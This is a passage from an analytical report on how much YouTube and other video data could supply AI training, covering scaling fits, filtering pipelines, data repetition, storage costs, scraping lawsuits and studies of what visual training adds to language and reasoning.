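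None of these numbers is large compared with the 10 trillion images that Epoch AI estimates exist. In the projection for picture completion at 64 by 64 pixels, ten times the compute requires about 2.7 times the images. On that trend, all 10 trillion would be enough for training with up to about 4 × 10³² FLOP. If only 1% were usable, they would be enough up to about 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times Grok 4's compute. So if the fits hold that far, the conclusion for images would hold under much heavier filtering than the conclusion for video.

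The team tested its predictions up to 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At four- to fivefold growth a year, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP from there would take five to six years, which roughly matches the five-year forecast. But developers can already train at that scale, since Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute. Pixel models are impractical because two established methods, MAE and DINO, reach similar accuracy with 4.6 × 10²⁰ and 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, thousands of times less. Developers therefore have little reason to use 10²⁴ FLOP on a pixel model.

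The forecast also extrapolates the fits nearly 3,000-fold beyond the largest test. Its main lesson for video is that a sufficiently detailed representation makes any large collection of images or video compute-limited. Reading 64-by-64-pixel video pixel by pixel at 24 frames a second would produce about 98,000 tokens a second, and at that rate YouTube would require far more compute than any forecast predicts.

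### What developers have trained on

Training runs have used a very small part of the stock of video. Summer-22B was trained on about 50 million clips of at least 81 frames, or 3.4 seconds. If the model processed 81 frames of each, the training set was about 47,000 hours of footage and roughly 500 billion tokens. Training took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, assuming the model has the 22 billion parameters its name suggests and saw each clip once.

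Tong and colleagues used video at almost exactly the rate of the central case. They sampled one frame a second, mostly from YouTube and existing research collections, and shrank each frame to 224 by 224 pixels. Dividing a frame into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, as they did in their raw-pixel experiments, gives 256 tokens. In one run, they trained a model with 1.5 billion active parameters on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion of video. The video tokens amount to about 560,000 hours if no video was repeated.

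Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a world model with an encoder of up to about 1 billion parameters, was trained on over a million hours of internet video. Emu3.5 (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, used about 790 years of footage, or 6.9 million hours. Its training data came to over 10 trillion tokens, mainly from video frames and transcripts. Training a 34-billion-parameter model like Emu3.5 on that many tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the same compute, the optimal number of tokens would be 2.6 trillion under the text rule and 18 trillion under Yin and colleagues' video fit, so Emu3.5's total falls between the two.

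The largest collections are from NVIDIA and LAION, a nonprofit that compiles open training data. NVIDIA began with 20 million hours of raw video for its Cosmos models, and LAION's Big Video Dataset reportedly has 10 million hours. NVIDIA trained the Cosmos family on 10,000 H100 chips for about three months. At 40% utilization, that is at most about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for all the models together.

| Run or dataset | Hours of video | Share of YouTube's 2.6 billion hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
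|---|---|---|---|
| Summer-22B | 47,000 | 0.002% | 7 × 10²² |
| Tong and colleagues | 560,000 | 0.02% | 9 × 10²¹ |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million | 0.04% | – |
| Emu3.5 | 6.9 million | 0.3% | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| LAION's Big Video Dataset | 10 million | 0.4% | Dataset only |
| Cosmos, raw footage | 20 million | 0.8% | Up to 3 × 10²⁵ |

Commercial video generators may have used more compute, but their developers publish little. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from about mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only three generate video: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI labels all three as speculative because its evidence is indirect. Meta reported slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP for its Movie Gen, users preferred the output of Sora and Veo, and OpenAI and Google had plenty of chips. Better output could also come from better data or methods, so the three may have used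 less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Whether compute or footage stopped them

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of Movie Gen's, would use 5.8 trillion tokens under the text rule and 46 trillion under the video fit. At 2,640 tokens per second of video, that is 600,000 and 4.8 million hours, or at most 0.2% of YouTube. NVIDIA and LAION have each gathered more raw footage than such a run could use, as expected if compute were the limit.

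The picture changes after filtering. From its 20 million hours, NVIDIA extracted about 100 million clips of 2 to 60 seconds for pretraining. Even if every clip lasted a full minute, they would total only 1.7 million hours. At the Cosmos tokenizer's 10,800 tokens a second, that is 65 trillion tokens, which by the video fit would support a compute-optimal run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. NVIDIA spent roughly that much on the whole family of models. It had far more raw footage than it could process, but perhaps no great surplus of clips that met its standards. (By the text rule, the same clips would be enough for a run of over 10²⁷ FLOP.)

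For a small developer, preparing the footage can take more effort than training the model. Ryu and Han report that their team spent most of its effort on the dataset. The project cost about $300,000, half of it for compute. One large processing run used 200 graphics chips for around 100 hours, and decoding the compressed video was the main bottleneck. By Yin and colleagues' fit, the best use of the team's 7 × 10²² FLOP budget would have been a model of about 4.6 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many tokens as the team had. On that measure the team was data-limited, although it had used only 0.002% of YouTube.

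Ryu and Han would dispute that measure. They consider 50 million clips sufficient for models with billions of parameters and argue that diffusion models need less data than models that predict video token by token. They say the latter typically train on hundreds of millions to billions of clips. Their 23 tokens per parameter are close to the text rule. But they did not train smaller models on more footage at the same budget, so their results don't show whether more clips would have helped.

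One of the largest companies, with enough compute for a second Grok 4, could instead use it to train a video model on 4 million to 47 million hours of footage, counted at 2,640 tokens per second of video, depending on which rule it followed. No company is known to have done so. The largest disclosed or estimated video runs used around 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, so the companies with the most chips have used them mainly for language models. In 2024, Epoch AI expected this to change if text became scarce while visual data remained plentiful.

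Chips are also in demand for running existing models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that uses a large data center for three months to train on video therefore gives up capacity it could sell or use for a better language model. If a video developer starts from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of Grok 4's budget, and its compute grows fivefold a year, it would take 7.5 years to have enough to train on all of YouTube in the central case.

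## How much of the video can be used: access, filtering, repetition and storage

The central estimate counts every hour on YouTube, but developers can't train on all of it. Google has the clearest right to use the footage. If Google filtered YouTube as strictly as NVIDIA filtered the videos for a recent Cosmos model, about 100 million of the 2.6 billion hours would remain. That is enough for a compute-optimal training run with 5.5 times Grok 4's compute. NVIDIA started with 35 million hours, and on the same assumptions its filtered clips are enough for a run with about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

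### Who may train on YouTube

The European Commission says in Irish Examiner's *EU opens investigation into Google’s use of online content for AI models* that anyone who uploads a video to YouTube must let Google, the site's owner, use it for several purposes, including training generative AI. It adds that Google neither pays creators for their videos nor lets them refuse. YouTube says its terms allow Google to use creators' work. YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training their own models on the same videos.

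The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google in December 2025. Sinico (2025), in *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*, reports that the investigation also covers Google's treatment of publishers. If the Commission finds that Google has abused a dominant position, creators might gain the right to refuse to let Google use their videos, which would reduce the amount of video it can use. Rivals might also gain access to videos they can't use now.

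Rivals can try to scrape the site, downloading videos automatically and without permission. Creators have accused many companies of this. Ted Entertainment, which runs the channel h3h3 Productions, and the golf video maker Matt Fisher sued Apple under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to digital works. According to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*, the plaintiffs allege that Apple used virtual machines that kept changing their internet addresses to keep YouTube from blocking them.

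Apple replied that anyone can watch YouTube videos, so downloading them does not necessarily circumvent anything. It also argued that the law does not cover YouTube's access controls because they are "ineffective" (Eslinger, 2026, *Apple Says YouTube's Bad Protections Doom AI Scraping Suit*). In October 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the case proceed. He reasoned that YouTube's measures restrict access to the site and its streaming technology, and that getting the videos another way can circumvent those measures.

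Other judges have reached similar decisions. Courts ruled against Snap in August (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026) and against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in early October (Atkins, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, 2026). A New York judge then refused to dismiss a suit against the video company Runway (Lidgett, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*, 2026). These rulings find only that the plaintiffs' claims are strong enough to continue, not that any company is liable. Suits against Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Amazon are pending.

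The circumvention claims concern how the companies got the videos, so a rival could lose such a case even if courts decide that training on copyrighted video is lawful. Until a court rules on the merits, rivals can't know how much of YouTube they can legally use.

The alleged scraping is also small compared with the stock of video on YouTube. The plaintiffs accuse ByteDance of taking millions of videos. Ten million videos of average length would total about 1.7 million hours, less than 0.1% of the hours on YouTube.

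Companies can instead use footage from their own platforms, and ByteDance, Meta and Snap all have plenty. The plaintiffs allege that these companies scraped YouTube anyway. If so, their own users' videos were presumably too few or of the wrong kind. A company can also record footage itself. NVIDIA has about 3.1 million driving scenes of 20 seconds each, filmed by seven cameras at once. That comes to about 120,000 hours if each camera counts separately, which is large for a driving dataset but very small compared with YouTube.

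Access alone can therefore determine which limit applies. At 256 tokens a second, 35 million hours of raw footage would be enough for a compute-optimal run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little less than Grok 4's training run used. All of YouTube would be enough for about 5,500 times as much compute. Google could be limited by compute for years while a rival with as many chips is already limited by data.

### From raw footage to training clips

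NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company filtered the data for Cosmos-Predict2.5, a family of models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars.

| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Raw footage | Over 200 million videos, 35 million hours |
| After cutting into shots and dropping those under 5 seconds | Over 6 billion clips of 5 to 60 seconds |
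| After filtering and removing duplicates | About 200 million clips |

The average raw video was about ten minutes long and yielded about 30 clips, of which only one was kept. A program first splits each video at the cuts between camera shots. Without this step, a model trained on a bread-baking video would learn that a view of a kitchen can suddenly change into a close-up of dough. The program then converts the clips to a common format and trims any black borders.

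NVIDIA applies the filters in sequence. The first scores how attractive each clip looks, and the second measures motion and would remove, say, a long still shot of the oven door. A third detects overlaid text, such as a list of ingredients. Two more detect technical distortion and oddities such as one video playing inside another. A vision-language model, which can describe what it is shown, checks the remaining clips for other faults last because it takes the most computation. NVIDIA also removes video games, cartoons and other footage that doesn't follow real physics.

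Finally, the program groups clips with similar content, compares them in pairs and keeps the version with the highest resolution. NVIDIA reports that about 4% of clips pass all the filters, but does not publish the share that each filter removes.

This pipeline produced about as many usable clips per hour of raw footage as the one for the first Cosmos models (5.7 compared with about 5), though the minimum clip length rose from 2 to 5 seconds. NVIDIA calls the newer pipeline far stricter than the older one, which kept 30% of clips, but the two pipelines' percentages are measured from different starting points. If the 100 million clips in the earlier pretraining set were 30% of the total, there were about 330 million clips before filtering. Even at 60 seconds each, those would cover only 5.6 million of the 20 million raw hours, so the older pipeline must have dropped most of the footage before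 it counted clips.

The share of hours kept could also differ from the share of clips kept. The 35 million hours of raw footage yielded 6 billion clips, so the average clip is at most 21 seconds long. If the surviving clips average about 21 seconds, they total 1.2 million hours, or 3.3% of the raw footage, so 4% is a reasonable round figure.

The 4% figure might be too high for YouTube as a whole, because NVIDIA chose videos from useful domains such as driving and handling objects, and a random sample would contain more junk. It might be much too low for a model with a different purpose. NVIDIA's filters would probably remove a lecture, because it has little motion and plenty of text on the screen, but it could be excellent material for a model that answers questions. The same is true of screen recordings and animated explanations of how a pump works.

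Ryu and Han filtered for motion more finely. They measured how each part of the picture moves between frames, and whether the direction stays the same over time. If the whole picture slides steadily in one direction, the clip is probably a still photograph with an artificial pan, so they rejected it. If nearby objects move faster than distant ones, the camera is moving through a real scene, which is what they wanted. They also limited the number of clips of people talking to the camera, which are overrepresented online.

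To find duplicates, they had a model describe every clip in three words and compared only clips with the same description. About 80% of clips had a unique description. This method greatly reduces computation, but it misses duplicates that the model describes differently.

Most video generators also need captions for training, because users will describe the videos they want in words. Titles are a poor substitute, since a video of mountains may be called "I'm so happy today". NVIDIA therefore had a model with 7 billion parameters describe every five-second window of the clips it kept. Captioning takes extra compute, but it doesn't have to reduce the amount of usable video, and a model that only predicts missing parts of a video doesn't need captions.

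The best filter also depends on the compute budget. A developer who can process only 1 million hours of video should choose the best million, but one who can process 100 million hours would do better to accept slightly blurry or repetitive footage than to train on the best clips dozens of times. NVIDIA chose to keep 4% at one compute budget, and a developer with more compute would probably keep more.

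### Training on the same clips again

Repeating video seems to help less than repeating text. Khandelwal and colleagues trained models of six sizes on 100 billion tokens of text and images. In some runs the image tokens were all different, and other runs used the same 5 billion up to five times. They described the value of repetition with the formula Muennighoff's team had used for text.

For vision, the estimated value of R\*, the constant that limits the benefit of repeating data, was 1.00. At that value, the second pass is worth 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, of an equal amount of fresh data. The third is worth 23%, the fourth 9% and the fifth 3%. However many passes a developer makes, the total is never worth more than twice the distinct data. The limit for sound is 2.76 times, and Muennighoff's team estimated 3 to 15 times for text.

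The raw results support the same conclusion. At every model size, five passes over 5 billion image tokens did no better than one pass over 15 billion different ones, although the repeated runs processed 67% more image tokens.

Doubling the effective stock of data quadruples the compute it can support, but if compute grows fivefold a year, that delays a shortage by only about ten months. Each repeated token also takes as much compute to train on as a new one. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that going beyond two passes is rarely worthwhile, but in their own planning example, a large model with 15 trillion text tokens and 1 trillion distinct vision tokens available, their formula gives 2.6 as the best number of times to repeat the vision data. A few more passes can be worthwhile when vision data is scarce and vision matters as much to the developer as text.

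These numbers may not hold for video. The experiments used still images and one tokenizer, and the team leaves long video to future work. All the models were mixtures of experts, and the team cites evidence that such models overfit repeated text faster than dense ones. A dense model might therefore benefit more from a second pass over the data.

It is unclear how much a model would gain from a second pass over the same video. Neighboring frames are so alike that the first pass already contains much repetition, which should make a second less valuable. But a model that reads one frame a second could see different frames on each pass. Diffusion models also get new random noise each time, so they never train on exactly the same task twice, even when a clip repeats. An experiment could settle this by comparing the gains from a second pass over 10,000 hours of video with those from a first pass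 over 10,000 new hours.

### Storing and moving the footage

Text takes up so little space that developers hardly need to think about storing it. The 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro take up about 130 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Video needs far more. In Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*, Ethan He, who worked on NVIDIA's first Cosmos model and then on xAI's video generator, Grok Imagine, roughly calculates that a billion videos of 5 megabytes each fill 5 petabytes, or 5,000 terabytes. Developers usually also store the compressed numerical version of each video that the model reads, which he says takes up about as much space as the videos themselves.

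Ryu and Han's settings support that last claim. Their encoder turns 3.4 seconds of video into about 890,000 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each second of video takes up roughly half a megabyte, about the same as in an ordinary internet stream.

During the interview, the hosts looked up Amazon's prices. Storing 5 petabytes costs about $100,000 a month, and moving that much out of Amazon's data centers costs about $230,000 each time. He estimated that storage and network traffic would total a few million dollars a month, before paying for any chips. For 10 petabytes, storage would cost $200,000 a month and each full download $460,000, so about four downloads a month would bring the total to $2 million. Most of He's estimate is therefore for moving the data, and a company that keeps its footage next to its own chips can avoid much of that expense. He agreed that this saves a lot, but noted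 that builders of AI data centers may not plan for so much storage.

Developers have to move the data repeatedly because they train many models before the final one. In He's experience, the biggest improvements come from fixing small bugs in the data and training programs, and a team makes progress by running as many experiments as it can. Ryu and Han found that some errors, such as rare kinds of corrupted file, appear only after a program has processed much of the data. Finding them all may take several complete passes over the footage.

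Each pass over the video may also require decoding it again. A compressed file mostly records changes between frames, so to get one frame, a program has to start from the last complete picture and apply every change since. Even if a model reads only one frame a second, the program still has to decode many of the frames in between. Ryu and Han reduced this work by passing decoded frames directly to the next steps. During training, separate machines prepared the clips and streamed them to the chips running the model.

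These costs weigh most on smaller developers, because in a compute-optimal run, doubling the footage doubles the storage bill but quadruples the compute bill. At the $1 per hour he used for an H100 chip in another rough calculation, the chips for NVIDIA's first Cosmos models would have cost about $22 million for three months. A few million dollars a month for data would add roughly a third or more to that.

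A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $350 million. At 256 tokens per second of video, it would need 44 million hours of footage, which would take up about 80 petabytes at half a megabyte per second. Storing that footage would cost $1.6 million a month, and downloading it once would cost $3.7 million.

Size is a greater obstacle for a rival that wants to copy all of YouTube. At the same half megabyte a second, the 2.6 billion hours take up 4,700 petabytes, which would cost over $90 million a month to store at Amazon's price. To copy them within a year, the rival would have to download about 150 gigabytes every second from a site that tries to block such downloads. Google already stores the videos as part of running YouTube.

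### The usable stock

The usable stock is the number of hours a developer can get multiplied by the share that survives filtering. Repetition can at most double its effect. The table uses 256 tokens a second and the text rule, as in the central case. It compares Google, assuming it can use every public video, with a rival that has NVIDIA's 35 million raw hours. It applies both NVIDIA's filter, which keeps 4%, and a looser one that keeps 20%, the same share as for web text in Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate.

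| Developer and filter | Hours kept | Tokens (trillion) | Compute that uses them once (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple if repetition doubles the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 4% | 104 million | 96 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 5.5 | 22 |
| Google, 20% | 520 million | 480 | 6.9 × 10²⁸ | 140 | 550 |
| Rival, 4% | 1.4 million | 1.3 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Rival, 20% | 7 million | 6.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.025 | 0.1 |

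With the strict filter, Google's date moves from the summer of 2030 to August 2026, or to the middle of 2027 with repetition. With the looser filter, it moves to the summer of 2028, or to the middle of 2029 with repetition. The rival is data-limited with either filter, with or without repetition. It would need 1.1 billion hours of raw video, or 43% of YouTube, to fill a training run of Grok 4's size after strict filtering. With the full benefit of repetition, it would need about a fifth of YouTube.

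The result is much the same with a video generator's rate of 2,640 tokens per second of video and Yin and colleagues' fit. After strict filtering, Google's footage would be enough for 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, and the rival's for 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For Google, whether data or compute is the limit depends mostly on how much of YouTube's footage it keeps after filtering. A video training run at the November 2026 trend level of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 5% of that footage. If less than a third of YouTube is worth training on, Google would run short of data for a video run of the size that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030, unless it could make up the difference by repeating footage.

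If video supplies only a tenth of a run's tokens, the multiples in the table rise a hundredfold. Google would then have enough video for several more years, even with the strict filter. The rival with 1.4 million hours would still have only enough for a run with a tenth of Grok 4's compute, or two fifths with repetition. With the looser filter, it would have 7 million hours, enough for a mixed run with about 2.5 times Grok 4's compute.

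## What video training adds to language and visual reasoning

Google may have enough usable video for several more years of mixed training runs. This video can make up for a shortage of text only if a model can learn from it what it would have learned from text. Experiments so far suggest it mostly can't. Models trained on a fixed amount of text predict other text about equally well with or without added video. Visual data does help with questions about pictures and with some kinds of spatial reasoning, including problems posed entirely in words.

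### Adding video to a fixed amount of text

Nobody has directly measured how much text a second of video is worth, but an experiment by Tong and colleagues comes close. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of raw video without captions. Then they tested how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

The model with video did as well as the text-only model or slightly better on pages from the same web collection. It did slightly worse on a collection of notes that was less like the training text. Adding captioned images instead of video gave worse results on both collections.

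Video did little harm, but it was a poor substitute for text. The model trained with video used twice the compute of the text-only model and ended up about equally good at language. Another 520 billion tokens of fresh text would have helped much more, since doubling the data reduces the data penalty by about 18% with the β of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for text.

This result is consistent with the video having no value, but also with the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that a second of video is worth 10 to 30 text tokens. At 256 tokens a second, 520 billion tokens is about 2 billion seconds of video, which by their estimate is worth only 20 to 60 billion tokens of text. That much extra text would reduce the data penalty by 1% to 3%, which an experiment like this could easily miss.

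The model also received only one frame per second, and it processed each frame as a separate picture. Without sound, it had no access to the speech, which may hold most of what is useful in a video.

### Pictures and the words around them

Wu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for documents that combine images and words, using models that predicted only the words. They estimated how much compute such a model needs to match a text-only model's loss on ordinary text. The table sets the text-only model's compute at 100 and divides each total between the two kinds of data.

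| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Compute on text | Compute on multimodal documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 95.2 | 9.5 | 104.7 |
| 20 | 91.5 | 18.3 | 109.8 |
| 30 | 89.9 | 27.0 | 116.9 |

Training on the multimodal documents saved some compute on text but used more than it saved. Each unit of compute used on them saved about half a unit on text at the lowest ratio and 0.37 at the highest. A developer with spare chips and little text might accept that tradeoff, but it would save little text. Because the optimal amount of data grows more slowly than compute, 10% less compute on text means only about 4% to 5% fewer text tokens.

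Even that saving may not come from the pictures at all, because the documents also contain words. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the images from that of the words by training pairs of models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received a blank token in place of each piece of an image. The words, their order and the training settings were the same for both.

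The pictures barely affected how well the models predicted ordinary text. Without them, the loss was between 0.095% lower and 0.128% higher, and the average difference was close to zero. So the saving in the earlier study presumably came from the words in the documents. The pictures did help the models predict the words that accompanied them, and helped more as compute grew. Blanking them raised the loss on those words by 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% at the largest.

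### Spatial reasoning without pictures

Training on pictures also helped models solve some problems posed only in words. *More Than Seeing* reports results on 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning. The largest model scored 44.3% after training with pictures and 39.9% after training with blanks instead.

The most consistent gains were in locating objects, following routes and planning moves. In one planning test, Blocksworld, the model reads a description of stacked blocks and has to list the moves needed to reach another arrangement. If a green block sits on a red one and the goal is to put the red block on a blue one, the model has to move the green block first. The model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of these problems, and the model trained without them solved 21.0%.

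The two models also failed in different ways. The one trained with blanks more often listed legal moves that never reached the goal (1,121 cases compared with 523), while the one trained with pictures more often attempted an illegal move, such as picking up a covered block (882 compared with 427). Pictures may have helped the model keep track of the goal arrangement, but they apparently didn't help it follow the rules.

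Increasing model size raised scores on the spatial tests far more than adding images did. Without images, scores rose from 15.1% for the smallest model to 39.9% for the largest. Adding images raised scores by 3.6 percentage points for the model with 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 points for two larger models and 4.4 points for the largest. The team did not repeat the runs with different random starting points, so chance may explain some of this variation.

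The earlier study by Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Training on image documents improved answers about mazes and maps described in words, especially in larger models, while the average score on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed.

Both studies used still images. Video might help more with routes and plans, because it shows how arrangements change over time. A team could test this by repeating the blank-image experiment with video. Giving a third model the same frames in random order would show how much of any gain came from motion.

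### Why one study found interference

Khandelwal and colleagues found that images make a model worse at text. According to their fitted formula, adding 100 billion image tokens to 1 trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. The added images also reduce the model's effective size for text by about 4%, because text and images compete for the same parameters.

The formula predicts much greater harm when a developer trains a model on equal amounts of text and images. The model would perform as if it had about 24% less text and 20% fewer parameters. Tong and colleagues used equal amounts of text and video and saw no such effect.

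The design of the models probably explains much of the difference. Tong and colleagues gave text and visual tokens separate feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token individually. Models in which both kinds of token shared these layers predicted text worse, with a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 15.93, compared with 15.13 for separate layers. The models of Khandelwal and colleagues had 16 experts available to each token, and text and images ended up using the same ones. When Tong and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts, most of the experts came to specialize in text and some in vision.

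The training tasks also differed. Khandelwal and colleagues' models had to pick each image token from about 131,000 options, while Wu and colleagues' models could ignore any visual detail that didn't help with the words.

Captions may also account for some of the interference. Tong and colleagues suspect that captioned images hurt text prediction because captions are written differently from ordinary web pages. Khandelwal and colleagues used captioned pictures as their image data, so their formula may partly measure the effect of the captions.

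| Study | Visual data | Does the model predict it? | Effect on predicting ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Video, one frame a second | Yes, by diffusion | Neutral or slightly positive on web pages, slightly negative on notes |
| Wu and colleagues | Images in documents | No | Small saving in text compute, at a higher total cost |
| *More Than Seeing* | The same kind of documents, with and without the images | No | Almost none |
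| Khandelwal and colleagues | Captioned images | Yes, token by token | Negative |

Only Tong and colleagues used video. Their results suggest that raw video is among the safer kinds of visual data to add, at least when the model has separate layers for it. But their model had only 1.5 billion active parameters, and nobody has published the same comparison for a model the size of V4-Pro or Grok 4.

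A developer who trains an existing language model on visual data also has to keep training it on text. Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a text-only model on 50 billion more tokens. The loss on text rose sharply when only 10 billion of those tokens were text and the rest were images and sound, but it stayed stable when 40 billion were text.

### Answering questions about pictures

Unlabeled video helps more when the task is visual. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images. They trained other models on 20 billion of those tokens plus 80 billion tokens of unlabeled video, captioned images or plain text. All of these models beat the one trained only on questions and answers.

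A developer can replace four fifths of the specialized data with raw video and get a better model. But plain text also worked, so the result doesn't show that the models learned something only video could provide. Question-answering data is narrow, and perhaps adding almost any varied material helps more than adding more of it.

In the team's larger runs, the mixture of text, video, captioned images and videos labeled with actions gave the best answers. They concluded that captioned images are essential for visual understanding. Captions link what is in a picture to words, while a silent video of a dog never includes the word "dog". A developer with plenty of video may therefore still lack enough data that connects video to language.

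Learning from text also helps models with images. When Tong and colleagues added text to a fixed amount of visual data, their models generated better images. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text helped their models describe images but interfered with generating them. The results differ for image generation, possibly because one study used diffusion and the other predicted images token by token.

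### Video models as problem solvers

Training on video may also produce a kind of reasoning that language tests don't measure. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues argued in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (September 2025) that video generators could become general-purpose tools for vision, as language models have for text. "Zero-shot" means a model does a task from instructions alone, without training on examples of it.

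The Google DeepMind team gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, and it produced an eight-second video starting from that picture. To solve a maze, for instance, it had to show a red circle sliding along the open path to a green one. The team calls this a "chain of frames", by analogy with chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps.

Researchers generated 18,384 videos to test Veo 3 on 62 tasks that they judged informally and 7 on which they measured performance. Within ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which was released a few months earlier. Veo 3 could also outline the objects in a photograph about as well as one of Google's image-editing models, though less well than software built for the purpose.

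Ten attempts is a generous allowance, because a success rate of as little as 14% per attempt can produce a 78% success rate over ten, and someone then has to pick out the correct video. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On a task of completing symmetrical patterns, the first-attempt success rate differed by 40 to 64 percentage points between the best and worst wording.

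It is also hard to tell how much of Veo's reasoning came from video. A language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and the authors think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. But when they drew the mazes in text characters, Gemini beat Veo on small ones and fell behind only at 9 by 9. Veo's training data is not public, and it may include some of the many videos people post of themselves solving mazes.

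*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) introduced a benchmark, MME-CoF, to test such claims more systematically. The paper also describes work in which video generators outlined organs in CT scans and predicted later scans in a sequence. These results are harder to explain by similar examples in the training data, since medical scans are presumably rare in general video collections.

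### Video and language models on the same puzzles

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares a video model and a language model more directly. Its main comparison is between CogVideoX1.5, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, and Qwen3, a language model with 4 billion.

The team left both models' original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones on each task. The language model received each puzzle as a grid written in text. The video model received it as a short video that shows the puzzle in the first half and the solution in the second. The video model also received the same neutral text every time, so it couldn't get hints from the instructions.

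The video model solved 16.75% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, which require inferring a rule from a few colored grids, and the language model solved 8%. The video model also needed far fewer examples to learn to connect two points with a valid path. After 100 examples, it succeeded in 87% of cases, compared with 20.5% for the language model, which reached only 79.5% after 3,000 examples.

The video model did better than the language model at Sudoku, Connect 4 and two other grid puzzles, but worse at finding checkmate in one move. The researchers suggest this is because the language model was trained on a lot of text about chess. The two models were about even at predicting patterns that develop along a single row of cells, but the video model was better when the patterns spread across a grid. A single row is easy to write as text, but writing a grid line by line separates cells directly above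 and below each other.

The format of the puzzles may explain part of the result, because the video model received the grids as images while the language model had to reconstruct them from text. The experiment also doesn't show whether motion mattered. To find out, the team would need to test a similar model trained only on photographs.

Neither model was large. The video model solved 12.5% of ARC-AGI puzzles with one attempt at each. Acuaviva and colleagues list two much larger commercial language models from 2024, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 21% each, and leading models have since far surpassed those scores. A developer therefore doesn't need a video generator to solve the puzzles, though many of these language models also train on images, so their scores don't measure what text alone can achieve. Video pretraining seems to reduce the number of examples a small model needs, which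 is useful when examples are scarce.

### Whether video models learn physics

A model that predicts video well should have learned something about how objects move. Wiedemer and colleagues show Veo 3 producing plausible videos of burning, floating and falling objects, but they didn't measure how well it models physics, leaving that to existing benchmarks.

One of these, *WorldModelBench* (2025), gives each generated video one point for each of five conditions it meets:

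- Objects don't start moving without a force.
- Solid objects don't deform or change mass.
- Liquids flow naturally.
- Objects don't pass through each other.
- Objects don't float in defiance of gravity.

This kind of check catches obvious errors but can miss errors of quantity. A dropped ball should fall about 4.9 meters in the first second, but a video in which it falls 2.5 meters might look slightly slow and still earn the point for gravity. A video in which nothing happens would earn all five points, so the score means little unless the requested event also occurs.

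Reviews of the evidence reach similar conclusions. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) finds that video generators are much better at making videos look realistic than at making them follow the laws of physics. Models that do well on one physical benchmark don't consistently do well on others, and tests based on real experiments reveal further errors. *World Models* (2026) concludes that the generators learn patterns that usually accompany physical behavior, such as objects falling, but don't apply physical laws as strict limits.

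The instructions can also reveal the outcome being tested. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a user asks for a falling apple, the apple may fall only because the instruction mentions it. A fairer test would show an apple coming loose from its branch and ask the model to generate the next few seconds without saying what should happen.

Even then, a model could succeed by copying similar videos from its training data. Testing it on realistic videos of everyday events can't rule this out, because training collections contain so many similar events. A team could instead train a model on collisions between slow balls and test it on fast ones. A model that had learned how momentum works would predict the fast collisions correctly, while one that had memorized typical cases would make the balls move too slowly.

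### Levine and LeCun on what models can learn from video

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (June 2025), Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues that text has an advantage that video lacks. The essay starts from the success of a very simple method, predicting the next word. Scientists tend to trust simple theories that explain a lot, such as Hooke's law for springs, so this success can suggest that the human mind also learns by prediction.

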